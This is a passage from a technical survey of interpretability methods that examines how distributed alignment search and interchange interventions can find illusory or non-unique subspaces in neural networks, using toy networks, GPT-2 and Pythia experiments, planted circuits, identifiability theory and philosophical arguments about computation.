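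Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict depends on these boundaries. Rotating their whole toy layer can make the illusory line the coordinate that carries the signal, leaving one of the other two coordinates disconnected and the other dormant. Wu and colleagues likewise think several descriptions of the toy network are correct. The two groups therefore largely agree about the toy example but disagree about whether components such as MLPs are meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues point out that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work. GPT-2's structure is another reason to respect the boundary, because the hidden neurons can affect the rest of the model only through $W_{\text{out}}$.

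Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that follows the natural variation in the activations will usually have a disconnected part, because nothing prevents earlier layers from using directions that later layers do not use. They are right, so a disconnected part does not prove that there is an illusion. The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ has a disconnected part, $h_2$, but its other part, $h_1$, varies with the input and drives the output. In $u$, the other part is $h_3$, which never varies on natural activations.

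They object that the searches in GPT-2's MLPs reached an IIA of at most 4.2%, while the model solves 91.6% of the examples. Their own searches in Alpaca had reached about 85%. They therefore regard the MLP result as a failed search, and nobody relying on IIA would have reported it as a discovery. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that closes half of the gap matters even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself. The MLP subspace changed the prediction in 13% of cases when it had 100 dimensions instead of one.

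One experiment with a low IIA does not show that a high IIA rules out the problem. The exchanges between facts did change the model's answers, and the line $u$ has an IIA of 1.

### What would count as proof of use

Wu and colleagues treat IIA itself as the evidence. In their view, a higher score gives more confidence in the algorithm, and a score of 100% makes it a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the tested interventions. If an exchange works through a normally silent pathway, they consider that a valid finding about the network's hidden structure.

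Makelov and colleagues want evidence that the direction distinguishes the inputs, that it keeps its effect without its disconnected part, that earlier components write to it, and that later ones read from it. The direction in GPT-2's running vector meets these conditions. It has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the running vector because nothing at the last token can bypass it.

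This proof relied on prior knowledge of the circuit, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar task would not have. Every direction in the running vector is connected to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues had to limit their check for disconnection to the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the main readers of the signal.

The two standards also support different claims. Wu and colleagues describe how the network behaves under intervention, while Makelov and colleagues want to know how it works without intervention. A direction can therefore meet the first standard and fail the second.

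### Activations that no input produces

An exchange can produce activations that no real input produces. Exchanging along $u$ gives (−1, 0, 1), and no input sets $h_3$ to 1. Wu and colleagues write that exchanges operate, by construction, on the set of activations that real inputs can produce, but this is true of the difference between two inputs, not of the result.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows how easily exchanging coordinates between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, we get $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. The paper proves that if the natural activations form a convex region (one without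 dents or holes), exchanges of single coordinates always stay inside it only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another rewrites activations with a sparse autoencoder, and the third is Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one cloud have to travel to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was.

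Such a departure can be harmless. Exchanging $h_1$ in the toy network gives (1, −1, 0), which no input produces, but the mismatch affects only $h_2$, which the later computation does not use. The departure harms an explanation when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

Grant and colleagues construct an example with two classes, A and B, and three hidden units whose activations add up to a score for A. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations for the two B examples makes the network classify both as A. For one of them, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural example of A. When they move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer classifies the example as A. They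 take this as confirmation that the unnatural activations caused the effect. The check doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the mixture is an even average of the two natural A examples, and the network does not classify that average as A.

The same intervention can also have delayed consequences. In an extended version of the network, the altered example is classified as A, as intended, while a value supplied by the context is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network classifies it as a third class, C. For an unaltered example, the threshold for switching to C would be at least 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values would miss this difference, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues also stress that whether such a change is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. For example, a change in a direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero doesn't affect a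 claim about the MLP's output, but it could undermine a claim about individual neurons.

### Training exchanges to stay close to natural activations

To reduce the departure, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For every exchange, they look for natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that they should have after the exchange. The average of these inputs' activations is the target, $h_{\text{CL}}$. With $h'$ for the activations after the exchange, the added loss is

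$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}}),$$

and a weight controls how much it counts relative to the usual loss.

In the toy network with −1 as the base and 1 as the source, the target is (1, 1, 0). The squared distance between the resulting activations and the target is 6 after an exchange along $u$, 4 after an exchange of $h_1$, and 0 after an exchange along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The loss is therefore lowest for the diagonal. Exchanges along the diagonal always produce natural activations, so they cannot activate $h_3$. But finding the diagonal would not show that $h_1$ matters and $h_2$ does not.

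Small weights on the new term reduced the earth mover's distance in Alpaca without lowering IIA. Another experiment used a synthetic task with ten classes defined by two features. Training on the new loss alone, restricted to the subspaces for the variables, reduced the distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was about 0.998 either way. The alignments also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

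The method needs natural inputs with the right combination of values, and no such inputs exist for some of the XOR exchanges. The loss also penalises harmless and harmful departures alike. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance lowers the risk but does not rule out a remaining hidden pathway, and they leave open how to recognise the harmful cases.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

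Liu and Chen (2026) studied this question in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They did this because nobody knows which exchanges succeed through the wrong mechanism in an unmodified model. The added pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark and fire only when an intervention pushes later activations beyond their natural range. Switching them off shows whether a successful exchange depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

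On Liu and Chen's pronoun task, wrong-route successes tended to leave the altered activations closer to natural ones than right-route successes did, so a large distance from the nearest natural activations would not have worked as a warning sign. Liu and Chen scored this distance by how often it was larger for a random wrong-route success than for a random right-route success, and the score was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The toy network has the same property. After an exchange along $u$, the activations are 1.41 from the nearest natural vector, while after an exchange of $h_1$ they are 2 away.

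Their own test reruns the model after the exchange, keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations scored up to 0.85, but it remained at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

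On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways worked through individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace that actually held the information, it still produced successes, mostly through the pathways. They had made these pathways easy to find and given them strong effects, so the figures show that DAS uses such pathways when they exist, but not how often they exist.

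In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful exchanges depended on neurons outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task did, but only when DAS had to avoid the main subspace. These low rates are encouraging but don't cover the case Makelov and colleagues described. Liu and Chen intervened on the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues already considered the search safer. Also, if an MLP writes an ordinary name-order signal into the running vector, the later neurons can stay within their natural range, so the test would detect nothing.

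### A part that does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, both learned directions had a larger effect than exchanging everything at the same location. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a general explanation. If we split the activations at a location into perpendicular parts, the effects of exchanging the parts add up to approximately the effect of exchanging everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, exchanging everything raises $h_1 + 3h_3$ by 2, with the line $u$ contributing 3 and the remaining directions contributing −1. By the same reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP would have an effect of about −55%.

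The paper finds such excesses in many models. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the last activation vector before the output moved the answer three times as far as exchanging the whole vector. Much of the excess comes from the training objective, because across 14 models, DAS came close to the effect of the whole vector when the researchers trained it to match that effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. In earlier layers, DAS also had effects at locations where exchanging everything had no significant effect. But an excess does not prove that the network doesn't use a direction. GPT-2's running-vector direction also has a larger effect than the whole vector, and it has the best independent support of any direction discussed here.

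### Control over the output and the normal route

An IIA of 1 shows that intervening on the subspace controls the output, at least for pairs like those in the test. Both $u$ and $h_1$ give this control, which is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to replace a fact may not mind if the edit uses a normally inactive pathway, as long as it has no unwanted effects elsewhere.

A perfect score does not show which route the network normally uses. Suppose we cut the connection from $h_3$ to the output in the toy network. Since $h_3$ is 0 on every real input, all the natural activations and answers stay the same, and exchanging $h_1$ still gives an IIA of 1. But exchanging along $u$ no longer affects the output, so its IIA drops from 1 to 0.5. The perfect score of $u$ depended entirely on a connection that contributes nothing when the network runs without intervention.

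## Which further tests and assumptions narrow the choice?

Cutting the connection from $h_3$ distinguished the line $u$ from $h_1$ in the toy network, but we had to know which connection to cut. Researchers who find several high-scoring subspaces in a trained network usually don't know this, so they need other ways to rule some of them out.

### Baselines for the search itself

DAS can score well by linking a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that steers the output. If it can do this for any two outputs, a high score is weak evidence about the variable under study. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measured how much of DAS's success comes from this flexibility. It tested Pythia models on 29 linguistic tasks, such as choosing "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators", then repeated each task with arbitrary answers.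 In the gender task, for example, the exchange had to switch the model's output between "dog" and "give" instead of "he" and "she". Gender is unrelated to "dog" and "give", so success on this control task must come mostly from the search.

The table shows the average effect of exchanging a single direction, measured as the change in the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

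| Parameters | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the real tasks, DAS has roughly three times the effect of a probe's direction. Most of that lead disappears after subtracting the control effect, and the probe is ahead in every model with 160 million parameters or more. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because Arora and colleagues pick the best token position after subtracting, which favours positions where the control effect is negative. They conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. DAS also had an effect in the one-billion-parameter model before that model had learned anything.

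Selectivity describes a search method, not a particular subspace. DAS might find the direction a model really uses for "he" and "she", then find an artificial one for "dog" and "give". Its selectivity would be low even though the first direction was right.

A random network can serve as a baseline for a particular result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show activity, proposes a significance test. One applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the original:

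$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score in the original network and $T_b$ is the score in randomised version $b$. With 19 randomised versions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. The researcher can randomise all the weights or only those in one block, rotate the activations at random, or shuffle the labels.

Makelov and colleagues in effect ran this test with $B = 1$ when they replaced GPT-2's MLP with a random one. The direction in the random MLP had a larger effect than the one in GPT-2's own MLP, so $p$ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The eight-layer maps that Sutter and colleagues trained would also fail the test, because they aligned random Pythia models almost perfectly.

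A test that randomises all the weights can still leave artefacts of this kind, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims it can't. With a threshold of 0.05, about one random network in twenty would still pass. A trained network also differs from a random one in ways unrelated to the candidate algorithm. For example, training often pulls similar inputs into tight groups, which makes it easier for a linear map to join two unrelated directions. A false variable could therefore beat the random baseline. The test also can't choose between subspaces with equal scores in the same network, such as the lines that pass in the toy example.

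### Finding out which inputs fail

A map may work only for the items it has seen, such as particular names. Sutter and colleagues showed this for the random Pythia model by testing its map on unseen names. Such a test rules out maps that depend on familiar items, but it reveals little unless the map scored well on those items. The search for a carry in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* did badly on new problems in both versions of the model, but the exchange had also worked on only 3.1% and 9.4% of the pairs that the researchers used to choose between runs. The search had therefore already failed, so the low scores on new problems are not evidence of poor generalisation.

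Because IIA is an average, it also doesn't show where an alignment fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) builds a graph of inputs, connecting two if the exchange between them works in both directions. It then looks for groups in which almost all pairs of inputs are connected. The alignment explains the network well within such a group and poorly outside it. If two subspaces have the same IIA, their graphs can show whether they fail on the same inputs.

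The grouping can be ambiguous. In the AND network with directions at 20° to the axes, exchanging $h_1$ failed on only one of the 16 pairs, with 01 as the base and 11 as the source. The graph therefore connects every pair of inputs except 01 and 11. If we require groups to be fully connected, the largest are {00, 01, 10} and {00, 10, 11}. We could call either 01 or 11 the badly explained input, but the exchange fails only when the two are paired.

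### Exchanging several variables at once

Testing one variable at a time can miss a conflict between variables. In the joint form used by *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, the exchange is

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(P_0\,R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j\,R\,h(s_j)\Big),$$

where $P_j$ keeps the block of coordinates for variable $j$, which comes from its own source input $s_j$, and $P_0$ keeps the coordinates that stay as they were on the base.

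In the handmade XOR network with $h_1 = h_2 = \min(1, A + B)$ and $h_3 = A + B$, $h_1$ passed as a match for "A or B" when tested alone but failed when exchanged together with $h_3$. The joint test uses a base and two sources, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on nine of them, so the joint IIA is 0.86. The test also rejects $h_2$ alone but accepts $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a pair.

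Joint exchanges do not settle every case. Alice's and Bob's accounts of the three-neuron network both passed all the joint exchanges that their own variables allowed, although their algorithms have different steps. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 1,000 inputs and two variables there are a billion, so researchers have to test a sample.

### Checking that the rest stays unchanged

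Huang and colleagues checked that changing a city's continent did not also change its language. Similarly, the carry study counted how often the exchange preserved the other digits of the answer. These checks show when exchanging a subspace changes more than it should.

One might also exchange everything outside the chosen subspace and see whether the output stays the same. But for an algorithm with a single variable that determines the answer, a perfect score already guarantees this. Taking everything except $U$ from the source produces the same activations as starting from the source and taking $U$ from the base. So

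$$N_{\text{rest} \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{U \leftarrow b}(s) = A_{V \leftarrow b}(s),$$

and if $V$ alone determines the answer, the last term is the algorithm's ordinary answer for $b$. Even the line $u$ passes. With −1 as the base and 1 as the source, exchanging everything except $u$ gives (1, 0, −1), which leaves the answer at −1.

Exchanging the other parts separately is more informative. The $h_1$ axis is perpendicular to $u$, and exchanging $h_1$ alone changes the answer, so assigning the variable to $u$ leaves out something that matters. If we assign it to $h_1$ instead, the remaining neurons are $h_2$ and $h_3$, and exchanging either has no effect. The test therefore favours $h_1$, provided that the parts are neurons. The line $u$ is also perpendicular to $h_1$, and if we counted it as one of the remaining parts, $h_1$ would fail too. A researcher therefore has to choose the units before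 running the test, which again raises the disputed question of whether components such as MLPs are the right ones.

### Smaller subspaces and agreeing methods

Another option is to prefer the subspace with the fewest dimensions. This removes directions that were added without affecting the score, such as $h_2$ in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$. It doesn't help choose between lines, which all have one dimension. It can also lead to the wrong choice if applied too early. In the XOR network above, the smallest locations for "A or B" that pass the single-variable test are $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ alone, but both fail the joint test. Running the joint test first leaves the pair as the smallest location among groups of neurons.

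Agreement between methods is useful evidence when they could have disagreed. In *CausalGym*, DAS and probes largely agree on which token positions matter most in each layer, although the effects measured with DAS are larger. In one task, Pythia-1B must continue "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with "any", but with "some" if the sentence begins with "The athlete" instead. The effects appear at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later layers. Probe training doesn't use the model's outputs, so the agreement between probes and DAS supports this account of where the information travels.

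This agreement concerns positions, and two methods can pick the same position but different directions. In the toy network, the difference between the average activations for the two inputs, the direction of greatest variation, and the line between the centres of the two clusters all lie along the 45° diagonal. The three methods that find these would therefore give the same direction, because they use only how the activations vary. None of them would reveal that the output depends on $h_1$ but not on $h_2$. DAS, restricted to that plane, would choose 22.5°.

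### When reasonable criteria conflict

We could require that an exchange produce only natural activations and that the subspace contain only what the output uses, but in the toy network no subspace with a perfect score meets both conditions. With −1 as the base and 1 as the source, exchanging $h_1$ gives (1, −1, 0). This changes only the coordinate that determines the output, but the two copies of $v$ now differ, which no input produces. Exchanging along the diagonal $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (1, 1, 0), exactly the activations of the source, but it also changes $h_2$, which the output ignores.

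| Criterion | $h_1$ | Diagonal | Plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Line $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA of 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only natural activations after the exchange | no | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing included that the output ignores | yes | no | no | no |
| One dimension | yes | yes | no | yes |

The line $u$ does worst and the plane is larger than necessary, but $h_1$ and the diagonal are tied on these criteria. A more flexible linear map doesn't remove the conflict. It could measure the difference between the inputs along $h_1$ alone, but it would still have to change both neurons to reach natural activations.

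Adding the loss for natural activations to DAS selects the diagonal, and removing disconnected directions selects $h_1$. Which is better depends on what else the network uses $h_2$ for. If a second output depends on $h_2$, exchanging $h_1$ alone would make the two outputs inconsistent, while exchanging along the diagonal would change both. Even then, $h_1$ would be the right answer for a researcher who wanted to know which neuron drives the first output.

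### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can test a search method on a network whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a tool by David Lindner and colleagues, compiles programs written in the RASP language into the weights of a transformer. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) notes that Tracr gives many discrete variables one dimension for each possible value. A variable with ten possible values then occupies ten coordinates, with one set to 1 and the others set to 0.

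Even here, the correct location is not quite unique. The ten coordinates always add up to 1, so the differences between inputs lie in a nine-dimensional subspace. Exchanging that subspace produces the same activations as exchanging all ten coordinates. A fair test would have to accept both, and a preference for fewer dimensions would favour the nine-dimensional subspace, which the compiler did not use.

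Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own coordinates. A method that works on them might therefore fail on a network that spreads its variables over many neurons. Interchange intervention training produces more realistic networks. It fixes the location of each variable, then trains the weights until exchanging activations at that location has the same effect as exchanging the variable's values in the algorithm. DAS instead searches for the location in a network whose weights are already fixed.

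Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that this training can reach a perfect IIA without confining the algorithm to the planned location. They illustrate the problem with a three-node network that computes $3x + 2$. The nodes could be $n_1 = 3x$, $n_2 = x$ and $n_3 = x$, with the output $n_1 + n_2 - n_3 + 2$. Exchanging $n_1$ always gives the right answer for the variable $3x$, because the other two nodes cancel. But exchanging only $n_2$, with 1 as the base and 2 as the source, raises the output from 5 to 6.

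They therefore added a second loss, which penalises any change in the output when an exchange involves a part that has no role in the algorithm, and called the method strict interchange intervention training. In their 16 main models, exchanges at the planted locations matched the algorithm on every validation example, and exchanges elsewhere never changed the output. Without the second loss, parts with no role in the algorithm often affected the output.

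The strict version still leaves some doubt about what the network does. Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero, and for some parts this changed the output. During training, each of these parts only had to have the same effect for every input in the task, so it could supply a constant that the network needs. Many researchers distrust zeroing because it produces unnatural activations, but Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not describe the models entirely accurately.

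Planted circuits, where the correct answer is known, did help to compare methods that search for circuits. Earlier evaluations on circuits worked out by hand could not distinguish ACDC, which removes connections one by one, from subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$).

Gupta and colleagues planted variables in whole attention heads and MLPs, and did not test DAS. They suggest planting variables in subspaces as a next step, so that others could evaluate DAS. Such a test would need some care because DAS depends on gradients, and the gradients in their models were very small, which may explain why two other gradient-based methods did badly.

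Two experiments described earlier provide the closest evidence on alignment methods. In the networks where Sutter and colleagues planted one of two algorithms, linear maps recovered the planted location and did not fit the rival algorithm, but a non-linear map fit both. The linear maps' success may depend on the planted variables being linear. Liu and Chen's results are less favourable, since DAS also found exchanges that worked through the pathways they had added. A search that succeeds at the planted variable's location may therefore also succeed elsewhere.

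### Uniqueness up to a class of transformations

An identifiability theorem could, in principle, replace some of this testing. It would state conditions under which all explanations that fit the evidence agree in some respect. Joshi and colleagues draw on causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover hidden variables from observations. Researchers usually assume that variables $c$, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produce the observed data through an unknown function $g$. They try to recover $c$ without knowing in advance what the variables are.

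Nobody can recover them exactly, because the data do not fix their order or units. The best one can usually hope for is

$$\hat c = P D c,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ rescales each variable and the permutation matrix $P$ changes their order. If the true variables are $(c_1, c_2)$, a method may return $(3c_2, -2c_1)$. Each recovered number still corresponds to one variable. A method that returned $(c_1 + c_2, c_1 - c_2)$ would have lost no information, but neither of its coordinates would mean sentiment or topic. A weaker kind of guarantee lets a smooth, reversible function stretch each variable separately, so the method recovers what the variables are but not their scales.

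These guarantees require the function $g$ to be reversible, since otherwise two settings of the variables could produce the same data. Usually $g$ must also be smooth. The data must contain enough independent variation, for example from several interventions on the hidden variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale if the differences are varied enough, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

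The toy network has the same problem. Its neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ always change together, so analyzing natural activations cannot show which one matters. Interventions can, because they change one without changing the other. A guarantee of this kind also concerns the variables that produced the data. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ encode $v$ equally well, recovering $v$ would not show which of them the network uses.

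Different tasks may need different guarantees. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for classifying inputs into two groups, it is enough to know the variables up to an invertible linear transformation. They suggest that steering requires the right subspace for a concept but not the individual directions inside it, while editing a single fact requires the individual elements. These are research proposals, and which guarantee is enough in practice remains to be shown.

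### A unique model can still predict wrongly

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that uniqueness up to such a class does not make a causal model correct about new actions. The model describes interventions, such as setting a variable to 5, but someone has to decide which real actions count as each intervention. If an action counts only when its results match the model's prediction, no experiment can prove the model wrong. The paper calls this interpretation circular. It proves that any interpretation with four apparently reasonable properties is circular, so one that allows the model to be falsified must lack at least one of them.

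Their example of cholesterol shows what can go wrong without circularity. Suppose, for illustration, that LDL and HDL cholesterol vary independently, and that a risk score for heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A model that contains only total cholesterol would predict that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5 on average. But if the extra cholesterol is all LDL, the score rises by 2, and if it is all HDL, the score falls by 1. "Raise total cholesterol by 1" does not specify which to raise, so a model of the total alone cannot predict both effects correctly. A subspace that combines two quantities can cause the same problem. In BERT, the "entailment" subspace held two words, and replacing one word could have a different effect from replacing both.

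A model can meet a formal definition of abstraction and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues take a variable $X$ with the values 1 to 4, all equally likely, and redescribe it as two independent bits, with 1 becoming 00. This meets one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of abstraction because every permitted intervention sets both bits. But if we count setting $X$ to 1 as an intervention that sets the second bit alone to 0, the two-bit model predicts that the first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, when it is always 0.

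Jørgensen and colleagues exempt neural networks from part of their worry, because setting a neuron's activation to a number is unambiguous. The network's code specifies exactly how the neuron affects later ones. The ambiguity can return with an alignment map, because "set the variable to true" then means whatever change to the neurons the map assigns to it. In the lookup-table construction for XOR, we picked those changes because they produced the algorithm's answers. This is close to the circular interpretation, and it explains why the resulting perfect score could not count as evidence against any algorithm. For the test to be informative, a researcher has to restrict the permitted changes on grounds other than the answers they produce, for example by allowing only linear maps or only exchanges of whole neurons.

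### One more input

Even a fully specified test covers only the inputs it uses. Suppose that $h_2$ in the toy network records a property that equals $v$ on all $n$ inputs tested so far but can differ from $v$ on other inputs. Exchanging $h_1$ and exchanging along the diagonal then both pass on all $n^2$ pairs of tested inputs.

Now input $n + 1$ has the activations (1, −3, 0). With (−1, −1, 0) as the base and the new input as the source, the difference is (2, −2, 0), which has no component along the diagonal. Exchanging the diagonal component therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and the network outputs −1 where the algorithm's output is 1. Exchanging $h_1$ still works. In the same network, the diagonal was a perfect alignment for $n$ inputs but fails on the next one.

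The alignment with $h_1$ could fail in the same way. If $h_3$ was 0 on every earlier input but the next one gives (1, 1, −1), then $h_1 + 3h_3 = -2$, and the network's answer is −1 even without an exchange. More generally, for any finite set of inputs, we can add a part to a network that does nothing on those inputs but changes the answer on another input. The old and new networks pass the same tests on the original set, so we cannot use those tests to determine which network we have.

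One response is to add a condition to the explanation, such as "this holds when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal". The explanation then makes no false predictions, but the condition does not show which neuron the answer comes from. Someone could accept the condition and still wrongly believe that the answer comes from $h_2$.

Another response is to bound the failure rate statistically. If 1,000 exchanges all succeed on pairs drawn independently from some population, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs in that population fail. This bound is useful for ordinary inputs but doesn't cover new kinds of input. Joshi and colleagues suggest addressing those with transportability theory, which describes when a causal effect measured in one setting carries over to another. Whether it can predict which prompts a model edit will work on is, they say, an open research question.

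In the toy network, we can avoid the problem by reading the weights. The output is the sign of $h_1 + 3h_3$ for every input, so we know in advance that $h_2$ is irrelevant and that $h_3$ could matter. A language model has no such short formula for its later layers, so a claim about how it will handle unfamiliar inputs needs a further assumption, for example that no part that was inactive during the tests will become active.

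## What may be claimed about what a network computes when several alignments fit?

Philosophers met an older version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a brain, or any other physical object, to carry out a particular computation. A natural answer, that the object's states match the computation's, implies that almost every object carries out every computation if any match counts.

### Rocks, walls and word processors

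Hilary Putnam argued for this conclusion in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Suppose that one alternates between the states A and B, and that we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let $s_1$ cover all its states during the first minute, $s_2$ those during the second, and so on up to $s_7$. Then define

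$$a = s_1 \text{ or } s_3 \text{ or } s_5 \text{ or } s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \text{ or } s_4 \text{ or } s_6.$$

The rock alternates between $a$ and $b$ exactly as the automaton alternates between A and B. We could group the rock's states differently to match any other automaton that takes no input.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the word processor Wordstar, so the wall is running Wordstar by the standard definition of computation.

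Chalmers replies that Putnam's match only describes what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from $a$ to $b$ however it got into $a$, but in a slightly different environment it could have gone somewhere else. The rock must also follow the automaton's rules for states it never reached during those seven minutes. Interchange interventions test such requirements, because they put a network into a state it did not reach on the base input and check what follows.

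However, Chalmers shows that these requirements are not enough. If a system records all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, it implements every automaton that gives the same output for every sequence of inputs. The match holds even for inputs the system never receives. For example, one automaton only outputs zero, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a record and a dial to the first, it also implements the second, because we can label each possible record with the state the prime-tester would have reached.

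Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps closely resembles this argument. A layer that loses no information about the input serves as the record, and the network must solve the task, just as Chalmers's system must give the right outputs.

Chalmers addresses this by describing computations whose states have several parts and requiring a separate physical region for each part. He notes that this extra structure would be lost if an arbitrary function of the whole system could determine each part. In a network, the strictest version of his rule would allow only alignments that match each part to a separate group of neurons. That would exclude the lookup-table map for XOR, but it would also exclude the two perpendicular directions in the AND network, which clearly hold A and B separately. Chalmers leaves room for a weaker rule, since a computer with virtual memory can move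 the same part of a computation from one place to another.

Even with separate regions, some false implementations remain possible in principle, but they require every part of the system to record the state of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large, so none could exist in practice. The theorem about networks avoids this growth by treating activations as exact real numbers, each of which can store unlimited information.

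Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar. His deeper objection is that a physical state counts as computational only relative to someone who assigns it a role. Chalmers answers that an observer can choose which description to test but not whether it is true. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) adds that there is "no canonical mapping" from an object to "the" computation it performs, since a computer can run a text editor and a clock at the same time. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir (2012) argues that theories that avoid Putnam's conclusion still allow one system to implement several automata at once. Similarly, a network with several perfect alignments matches more than one algorithm, though not every algorithm.

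### Which maps count, and what a state represents

Geiger, Harding and Icard turn Chalmers's idea into a definition for causal models. A network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted maps, if one of those maps can redescribe the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. DAS tests this claim for the class of rotations. If the class contains every invertible function, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

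They are willing to accept even the second version as a definition of implementation, because the map guarantees control. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, some operation on the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such implementation explains how the network behaves.

Control of this kind can also be of very little use. We had to know how to produce either output before we could build the lookup-table map for XOR, so the map gave us no new control over the network. But a rotation learned on one set of inputs and reused on others gives control in cases that nobody worked out beforehand.

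Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore connect good explanation with generalisation. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, as in the hierarchical equality task. If she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only for a limited set of things. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues, who later found that locating variables with linear maps helps predict how a model behaves on changed versions of a task. For instance, an algorithm for comparing prices should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira.

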